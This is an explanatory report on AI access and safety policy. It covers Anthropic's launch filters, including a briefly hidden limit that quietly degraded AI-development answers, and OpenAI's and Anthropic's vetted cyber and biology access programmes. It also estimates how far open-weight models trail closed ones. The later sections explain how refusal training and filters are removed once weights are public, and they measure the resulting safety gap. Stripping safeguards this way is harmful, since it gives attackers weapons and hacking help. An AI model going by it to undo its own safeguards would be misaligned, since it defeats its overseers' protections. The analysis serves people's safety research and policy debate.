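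Anthropic defends the broad launch filter by arguing that waiting for a narrower one would have delayed Fable by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the realistic alternative to a model that sends users back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time.

This is a good argument for the launch. A biologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 had roughly what she had the week before, and everyone else had something better. The argument is weaker for long tasks, where switching models partway through can do more damage than starting with Opus, and for software without fallback. It also weakens over time. Five months after the launch, speed of release no longer explains the continued block on biology research, so the block has to be justified by the danger of the model's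 abilities.

### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5's restriction on AI development, initially hidden from users, covered work on building frontier language models, such as setting up large training runs or designing AI chips. According to the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), the adjustments to the model could include steering its internal activity and making small changes to its weights.

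Anthropic expected to affect 0.03% of traffic, and that traffic was concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about three in ten of their requests would have been affected. AI developers probably send much more than average, which would lower the share, but the figure for all traffic is still a poor measure of the effect on them.

Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up rival developers that might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. In a statement reproduced in Willison's post on the reversal, the company said it hid the measure because people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, and making one robust enough takes time. It said a hidden safeguard could ship quickly, target requests more narrowly and produce very few false positives.

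Anthropic's covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5 drew immediate criticism. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, even if they were frustrating. He objected to a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying the user, and asked why Anthropic had not used an ordinary classifier here too. Others objected to the restriction itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI as arguing that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the claim that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly.

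The objection to secrecy is the stronger one, because users cannot respond to a loss of quality they do not know about. A researcher who gets an open refusal can rephrase the request, try another model or do the work herself, and at worst she loses the help. If she unknowingly gets a deliberately poor answer, she may spend days looking for a mistake in her own code, or abandon a sound idea because the experiment failed. Secrecy also harms people whose answers are not degraded, because they cannot tell that they are unaffected. Anyone working near the restricted subject has to check every answer or stop relying on the model.

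Within about two days of the launch, Anthropic switched to a visible fallback and apologised. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The change addressed the secrecy but not the objection to restricting AI research, and Willison wrote that he would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category.

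## Who can get a less restricted version, and on what terms?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic set up programmes for professionals whose work their filters deliberately block, such as penetration testers. Applicants prove their identity and accept extra security and monitoring, and in return the company relaxes some safeguards. The programmes cover cybersecurity and, on a smaller scale, biology. Fable also restricts AI developers' work on frontier models, but Anthropic offers them no equivalent programme.

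### OpenAI's route: verify people, then widen access

OpenAI launched its programme on 5 February. It argued in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that a request often doesn't reveal the user's intent, so the company should check the user as well. It also expected other models with strong cyber skills, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon, and wanted defenders to have OpenAI's models first.

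In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses fewer security tasks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reports that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. But OpenAI was also selective, releasing the variant first to a limited set of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

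GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates what each level unlocks. A user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner that looks for affected versions. For a vetted user, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. If the user then asks it to run the exploit against a live website, it declines, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber goes ahead. OpenAI trained this variant mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the higher level mainly narrows the safety gap.

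The programme now belongs to a product line called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attacks. For individuals, who can apply only for Blue, OpenAI sets out these steps:

1. Be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan.
2. Turn on Advanced Account Security, which replaces passwords and emailed codes with stronger ways of signing in.
3. Register a physical security key, a small device that a fake login page cannot copy.
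4. Verify their identity.
5. Wait for a decision, since completing the steps does not guarantee approval.

Someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account for good. Existing members had until 1 October to meet the same requirements.

Blue covers work such as malware analysis and checking reported vulnerabilities. It relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and several other models, but under OpenAI's current terms not on the newest ones, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Relaxed safeguards on those two require Red, which is open only to organisations, although OpenAI says some individuals may get it as an exception. Red also includes the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber, but its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval. Members of either tier may not resell their access or build it into products for customers. Even after approval, a company that wants zero data retention, under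 which the provider keeps no copy of a customer's requests, has to arrange it separately.

### Anthropic's route: start with a few critical organisations

Anthropic itself chose the first organisations to get access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic. Anthropic limited access because it wanted these flaws fixed before attackers had comparable models, and because it did not yet have safeguards good enough for a general release.

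In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. The new members were based in more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access. Anthropic estimated that, for most members, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

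Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also concedes that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Two hundred members would be at most 0.1% of that group.

A small group can still protect many outsiders. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, its customers get the fix without joining the group. But nobody in Glasswing is likely to examine the billing software that a small hospital wrote for itself. OpenAI's wider scheme could reach that hospital's security staff, though it means trusting far more people. Identity checks make misuse easier to trace, but they can't show in advance how someone will use the model.

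In August, Anthropic found a way to reach more defenders without vetting each one. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest risk because a malicious user can steer the model. Business customers can therefore have Mythos 5 scan their own code through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. They can't prompt the model themselves, so they can't ask it for an exploit. This suits the hospital but not a penetration tester who needs the exploit.

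Her route is the Cyber Verification Program. Until October it had one level and relaxed the safeguards only on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three tiers that replaced that level on 6 October. All three now include Mythos 5.2, and Glasswing's members are moving into the highest. The table compares the three tiers with OpenAI's two.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Main limit |
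|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals, organisations, governments | Defensive work, such as malware analysis | Newest models keep standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Penetration testing and exploit development | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, such as malware analysis | No penetration testing or exploit development |
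| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Penetration testing and exploit development | Up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Attack tests on critical systems, such as power grids | Up to 25 users; US government helps review applicants |

Anthropic and OpenAI have partly reversed their positions on individual access since April. An approved individual can now use Anthropic's strongest model for defensive work, while OpenAI relaxes its safeguards for individuals only on older models.

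### What Anthropic asks for in return

Individuals applying to Anthropic need a physical government photo ID, not a copy, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying for an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number.

Red Team Access requires considerably more. The organisation must confirm that it runs background checks, controls the devices its testers use and restricts their outgoing network connections. An in-house team must also show that its employer has a real security programme, that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and that the testers are qualified, for example through certifications or published research.

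Members also give up some privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Some customers who already have zero data retention can keep that arrangement, and Anthropic is preparing a system that would store the data on the customer's own infrastructure.

Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems. A firm that tests its clients' systems needs a second approval, and its own staff must operate the model and review the results before the client sees them. Prohibited uses at every tier include extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and mass destruction of data. Approved members may still have legitimate requests flagged by mistake.

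Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

### Access for biologists

The Cyber Verification Program leaves the biology safeguards in place, so it doesn't help biologists. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, which gives professionals a version of Mythos with safeguards designed for research and development. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants. Researchers can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic has not announced how many participants have enrolled.

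OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is narrower than its cyber programme. It is open only to select institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, so a biologist working alone, or at a small company without such an agreement, cannot apply. Eligible institutions request an application through their account representative, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks anything related to weapons.

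### Who is left out

Independent researchers are the most clearly excluded, because both companies reserve penetration testing and exploit development for organisations. A freelance tester could register a business and apply to Anthropic as a firm. The firm would then need to hold a recognised accreditation, belong to one of two industry schemes, or have recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. Otherwise, it must be at least a year old and have at least two certified testers, which rules out anyone working alone.

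Small companies can qualify, but background checks and dedicated devices are a heavier burden for a three-person firm than for a bank. Anthropic also does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model, which is a further problem for security start-ups that want to sell such tools.

The strongest evidence that organisations outside the United States get less access comes from the summer. After the export controls in June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations first, while foreign members of Glasswing had to wait. Mythos 5.1 also went only to US organisations at its September launch. The October terms have no such rule. However, an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's capabilities or compel access to them.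 It also says Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It names no countries, so foreign applicants cannot tell in advance how much their location will count against them.

Both companies' rules require individuals to verify their identity, which excludes people who won't hand over identity documents. How many people this deters is unknown. Some may have good reason to refuse, such as a researcher who publishes under a pseudonym because criminals have threatened her.

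### Private companies as gatekeepers

A security practitioner's post, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, compares these programmes to the checks banks run on their customers. Banks give extra scrutiny to customers whose activity looks unusual. Offensive security work looks unusual by nature, so the people who do it get the most scrutiny. The post also questions whether Anthropic's motive is safety or protection from legal liability.

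Governments set most of the rules for banks' checks, but AI companies largely write their own. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion, and a rejected applicant can only reapply to the same company. These decisions also affect competition. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, had access to the model as founding partners of Glasswing, while their uninvited rivals did not.

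The usual defense of vetting is that a company that doesn't vet users has to treat them all alike, so it can't help a hired security tester write exploits without also helping criminals. This is a convincing argument for vetting, but a weaker one for leaving it solely to the developer, since an outside body could set the criteria or hear appeals. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such large-scale security projects. A government could also be involved, and the US government already helps review applicants for Specialized Access, but that does little to reassure a foreign company worried about depending on American decisions.

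The choice is also less stark than the reply suggests, because Claude Security gives customers some of Mythos's defensive benefits without anyone having to decide which customers deserve direct access.

Judging how well the vetting works would require knowing at least how many legitimate applicants each company turns away and how many approved users go on to misuse the model. Neither company includes these figures in its programme terms or announcements. OpenAI's "thousands of individuals" was a plan, and Anthropic's total of about 200 counts Glasswing members in June, before the October expansion. *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program*, an announcement by a security company that was accepted, promotes what the company calls the first public map of how the industry uses the programme, but a map of members cannot show who was rejected.

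Some people may have bypassed the vetting. The Slop, an AI-run news site, cites a TechCrunch story about a report that an unauthorised group had gained access to Mythos. This evidence is weak and second-hand, and it doesn't show how often approved users break the rules.

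## How far behind the best closed models are open-weight models?

Most estimates from 2026 put the leading open-weight models three to seven months behind the leading closed models. The lag is longer on private tests and on long tasks. People who don't qualify for trusted access can still download an open-weight model, though it will be weaker than the best closed one.

### Computing the lag

To compute lag, take an open-weight model's score on some test and find the first day a closed model scored at least as high. If the score is *s* and that day is *T*(*s*), then on any later day *t*

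lag = *t* − *T*(*s*).

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. This puts models that took different tests on one scale. For Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the calculation goes like this:

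1. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026. The model scores 337.
2. The first public closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September.
3. The lag at release was therefore 64 days.
4. By 3 December another 29 days had passed and no open-weight model had overtaken Kimi, so the lag was 93 days.

The lag grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops. The lag at release is therefore shorter than the average lag over time. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scores 323, a level Fable 5 reached in June. Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights were released on 1 December and 177 days behind two days later.

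### Why lag and score can move in opposite directions

On 3 December the best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points more than Kimi and 45 more than Ergo. Kimi's shortfall in score widened immediately when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, while its lag in time grew by the usual one day.

If closed models improve at a steady rate, open-weight models trail them in capability by roughly that rate multiplied by the time lag. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

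If open-weight models are six months behind and closed models' scores rise by 6 points a year, the shortfall is 3 points. If the lag then falls to four months but closed models now gain 14 points a year, the shortfall is about 4.7 points. It has grown by more than half even though the lag has fallen by a third. The opposite can happen when closed models stall, with the shortfall shrinking while the lag grows.

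A security tester choosing a model today needs to know the shortfall on her own tasks (*B* − *C* in the first section). Lag is more useful for judging when abilities now limited to closed models might appear in downloadable ones, but it describes the past. Kimi's 93-day lag is the time since a closed model reached Kimi's level. How long open-weight models will take to reach Fable 5.2's level is still unknown.

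### Estimates of general ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in capability was 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, while Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

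Epoch AI repeated the exercise for January to May 2026 and found that open-weight models trailed by four months on average and scored 8 points lower, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind, because the earlier estimate had a wide interval and the method had changed from averaging over score levels to averaging over days.

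Both analyses also count an open-weight model as having caught up if its score is not significantly lower than the closed model's. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, the lag for 2026 rose from four months to six. Six months fits the 8-point shortfall better, because closed models gain 14 points a year and so need almost seven months to gain 8.

Raschka's figures for individual releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb uses a different Artificial Analysis index and finds gaps ranging from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. Raschka avoided that index for comparisons over time because its tests change between versions.

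Using the same tests throughout would not solve the problem. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark is suited to the models of its time. A test that challenged models in 2024 may be so easy now that open and closed models both score near 100%, which makes the lag appear to vanish. A test written for today's models would have been too hard to show differences between those of 2024.

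### Estimates for cybersecurity

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of the lag in cybersecurity, which put open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models. The two ends of that range come from different kinds of test. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

The first kind is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. AISI rates 18 as suitable for technical people without security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write). GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February.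 DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second kind of test is a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. One of these, The Last Ones, involves 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when it was released.

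AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The networks have no human defenders, as in AISI's tests of Mythos 5.

AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, closed much of that gap. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Barry's estimate uses Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, an index that combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of building exploits. On the same index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend when it appeared.

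Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Their conclusion is that both models can do this kind of work, even if their scores differ. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and has argued for restricting such models.

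In Z.ai's own results, the lag varies by skill. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, where Mythos 5 had scored 83.8% in June. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, so it was about two months behind on that test. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models build attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

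On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 is closer to the older Mythos Preview. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on CAISI's own version of the benchmark. GLM-5.3 was therefore roughly level with June's best model at reproducing known flaws, but slightly below April's best model at turning flaws into attacks.

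A model can also be closer to the best closed models in general ability than in cybersecurity. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's general measure, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest closed models in cybersecurity.

According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research measured cyber ability by how long the tasks a model can handle would take a human. Across 291 tasks, open-weight models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. The length of task that the best models could handle was also doubling about every 5.7 months, so the best open-weight model could handle tasks roughly half as long as the best closed model could.

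### Why estimates for the same model differ

GLM-5.2 is useful for comparing methods because several groups tested it within weeks of its release on 16 June. The CAISI lags in the table come from the release dates of the models CAISI considered similar.

| Source | What it measured | Closed model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
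| AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

Z.ai itself placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, which would mean it lags by two months at most. On a private programming test, however, CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

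**Public and private benchmarks.** Developers can practise on public benchmarks, and the questions can end up in a model's training data. In the first half of 2026, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. The lag is the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model passing the same score, measured at a series of scores.

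CAISI's results show a similar pattern. On GPQA Diamond, the public set of science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Part of this contrast arises because GPQA is easy enough that strong models all score near the top. But the gap was also smaller than on PortBench on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, where GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%.

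Epoch AI acknowledges that open-weight models' weaker results on private tests could mean that its index understates the lag. Mowshowitz's *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* goes further and treats an open-weight model's benchmark scores as a ceiling on its real ability. But private tests may overstate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Some of the private benchmarks are also only partly private, and OpenAI had access to one of them, which could have inflated the closed models' scores. The difference between public and private results is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

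An open-weight model that can do each step of a job may still fail to finish it, as GLM-5.2 did on AISI's network. Digital Applied (2026), a commercial blog, reports that GLM-5.2 scored 13.0 on SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming tasks, and Opus 4.8 scored 26.0.

In Z.ai's timed test of attack building, the closed model's lead grew as the models got more time. After two hours, Mythos 5 had completed 181 tasks and GLM-5.3 had completed 105, a lead of 76. After six hours, the totals were 247 and 130, a lead of 117. Someone who wants a single function written may notice little difference between two models that perform very differently on a day-long project.

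A model's score depends on its instructions, its software tools and how many tokens it may use. When CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5% to 10% higher. AISI made no special effort to get the best from the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

The token limit can matter much more. In the Lyptus study, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million increased the length of the tasks it could handle from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the study's rate of progress, that gain equals about ten months of improvement, which is longer than the lag the study measured. An attacker or defender who can afford a large token budget may get more from an older model than the published lag would lead them to expect, as long as the older model makes good use of the extra tokens.

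**Safeguards during testing.** CAISI turned off the classifiers and other outer safeguards on closed models before measuring their abilities, but left refusal training in place. Its lag estimates therefore mostly exclude the safety gap. Raschka's estimates, by contrast, use the public version of Fable, whose fallbacks may have lowered its score and made open-weight models look slightly closer than they were.

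### Models that the public cannot use

Most estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but developers often have stronger models before then. Raschka and Epoch AI both note this limitation. The lag behind the best existing model is therefore longer than the published figures, by an amount outsiders usually can't determine.

Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of the difference, since Anthropic announced it 63 days before the public could use Fable 5. If Mythos Preview already had Fable 5's general ability, Ergo was 240 days behind on 3 December rather than 177 days. Anthropic must also have had Mythos Preview for some time before announcing it.

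Developers of open-weight models also hold back their models, often briefly. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own API from 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two weeks before it planned to publish the weights. The measured lag includes these delays because it runs until people can download the model. Open-weight developers may therefore be a little closer to closed developers than the lag implies.

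### What open-weight models cost to use

At their developers' advertised prices, the open-weight models AISI tested cost less than the older closed models they matched.

| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on a simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One narrow task that both models always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
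| One narrow task that both models always solve | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

The narrow-task figures cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so they don't apply to harder tasks. A cheap run is poor value if the model gets stuck at step 11 of 32. AISI also ran the open-weight models on other companies' machines, where prices may differ from the advertised ones.

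Some of the saving comes from the passage of time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.2 over the four months between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was about 2.5 times cheaper on the narrow tasks, which is not far from what one would expect of any newer model with the same ability, open or closed. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5, far more than the trend can explain.

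Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2 on its API, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Other companies can also host the model because Z.ai's licence allows commercial use. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

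### The hardware for running them privately

The largest open-weight models need a lot of chips. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights, according to Digital Applied. Storing them at one byte each takes at least ten H100s, which would cost $250,000 at the early-2025 price, not counting servers, electricity and working memory.

Kimi K3 is nearly four times as large. Willison quotes Moonshot's figure of 2.8 trillion weights. Storing them at one byte each would take at least 35 H100s, which would cost $875,000 at the same price. Using half a byte per weight would halve the number of chips but usually reduce quality somewhat.

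Models of this kind often use a design called mixture of experts, which divides much of the network into parts and uses only a few at a time. GLM-5.2 has 256 such parts and uses eight for each token. This greatly reduces the computation, but the chips still have to hold all the weights because the next token may need different parts.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on rented Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 chips, which are newer than the H100 and have more memory. It used the one-byte version, apparently the same one that Z.ai serves to its customers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that the setup worked. A company with a cloud account and a capable engineer could do the same, paying only for the hours it uses.

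Models that run on home computers are further behind. A high-end gaming graphics card has about 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory, so GLM-5.2 would need about two dozen of them. Home computer owners have to wait for a much smaller model to reach the same ability. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models of any kind within a year. If that still holds, a model that runs on a gaming computer should match Fable 5's benchmark performance by June 2027.

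## Do safeguards survive once the weights are public?

Most safeguards do not survive. The developer's classifiers and account bans don't apply to copies run elsewhere, and anyone able to retrain the model can undo its refusal training. It is harder to add knowledge that the developer kept out of the model. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked well in biology experiments on small models, but it has had a much smaller effect on hacking ability.

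### What happens to safeguards after release

A developer can publish filters along with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can easily turn them off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). The developer also can't withdraw a bad version. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published that August, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

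Refusal training doesn't survive retraining, because it changes the model's behaviour much more than its knowledge. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage, when it processes trillions of tokens of text. Refusal training comes later and teaches the model which requests to refuse. Further training can change that behaviour while leaving the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds only a "wrapper" on top of a model's existing abilities.

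Researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models after pretraining, with limited success. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one small adjustment to the weights. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them harder. People have already published thousands of text models altered specifically to disable safeguards.

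Retraining the largest models is expensive. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that this limits the risk mainly to well-resourced groups. But they also note that one person can alter a model and pass it on to many others, who then need only the means to run it. The safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, produced the framework jointly.

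Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A hospital that adapts a model to its own paperwork could therefore end up with a less guarded model than the one it downloaded.

### Measuring what refusals hide

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer a way to measure the safety gap for dangerous requests. The toolkit, from the research group FAR.AI, tests a model before and after removing its refusals and calculates

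effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the model's score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test with nearly 4,000 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless, but answering them takes knowledge related to weapons and attacks. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers, such as for help with a biological weapon. Dombrowski and colleagues measured them separately because they knew of no test that paired realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could be dangerous.

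On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion weights, to about 85% for the largest, with 405 billion. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from typically below 5% to as much as 95%. The table uses 5% and 95% for both models, so its products are upper bounds.

| Llama 3 model | Safeguards | Accuracy | Compliance | Product |
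|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | On | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 1 billion weights | Off | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| 405 billion weights | On | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion weights | Off | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

On these figures, the safety gap grows with model size, from about 0.49 to about 0.77. The measured values rose with size when safeguards were off but stayed below 0.05 at nearly every size when they were on, although Llama 3.3 70B complied more often than the others. The Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, followed the same pattern. A developer who tested only the released versions would see almost no difference in danger between a small model and a large one.

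The formula probably understates how much knowledge grows with model size, because it counts correct guesses as knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, not far below the smallest Llama model's 55%. A standard correction for random guessing lowers that 55% to (55 − 25) / 75, or 40%, and the largest model's 85% to 80%. By this measure, knowledge doubles from the smallest model to the largest, while raw accuracy rises by only about half.

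A model can pass a multiple-choice test without being able to give usable instructions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure will be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. A score of 0.81 therefore doesn't mean the model would help an attacker succeed 81% of the time. Removing safeguards can also damage a model. One technique lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia by 10 to 30 percentage points, while another had almost no effect.

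There is less evidence from newer models, but it supports the same conclusion. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, describes a pilot benchmark from Tech Against Terrorism that covers the major closed and open-weight models. Open-weight models that people had altered to stop refusing had almost no guardrails left. In cybersecurity, some models rarely refuse even before they are altered, as OpenAI found when it tested gpt-oss.

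### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

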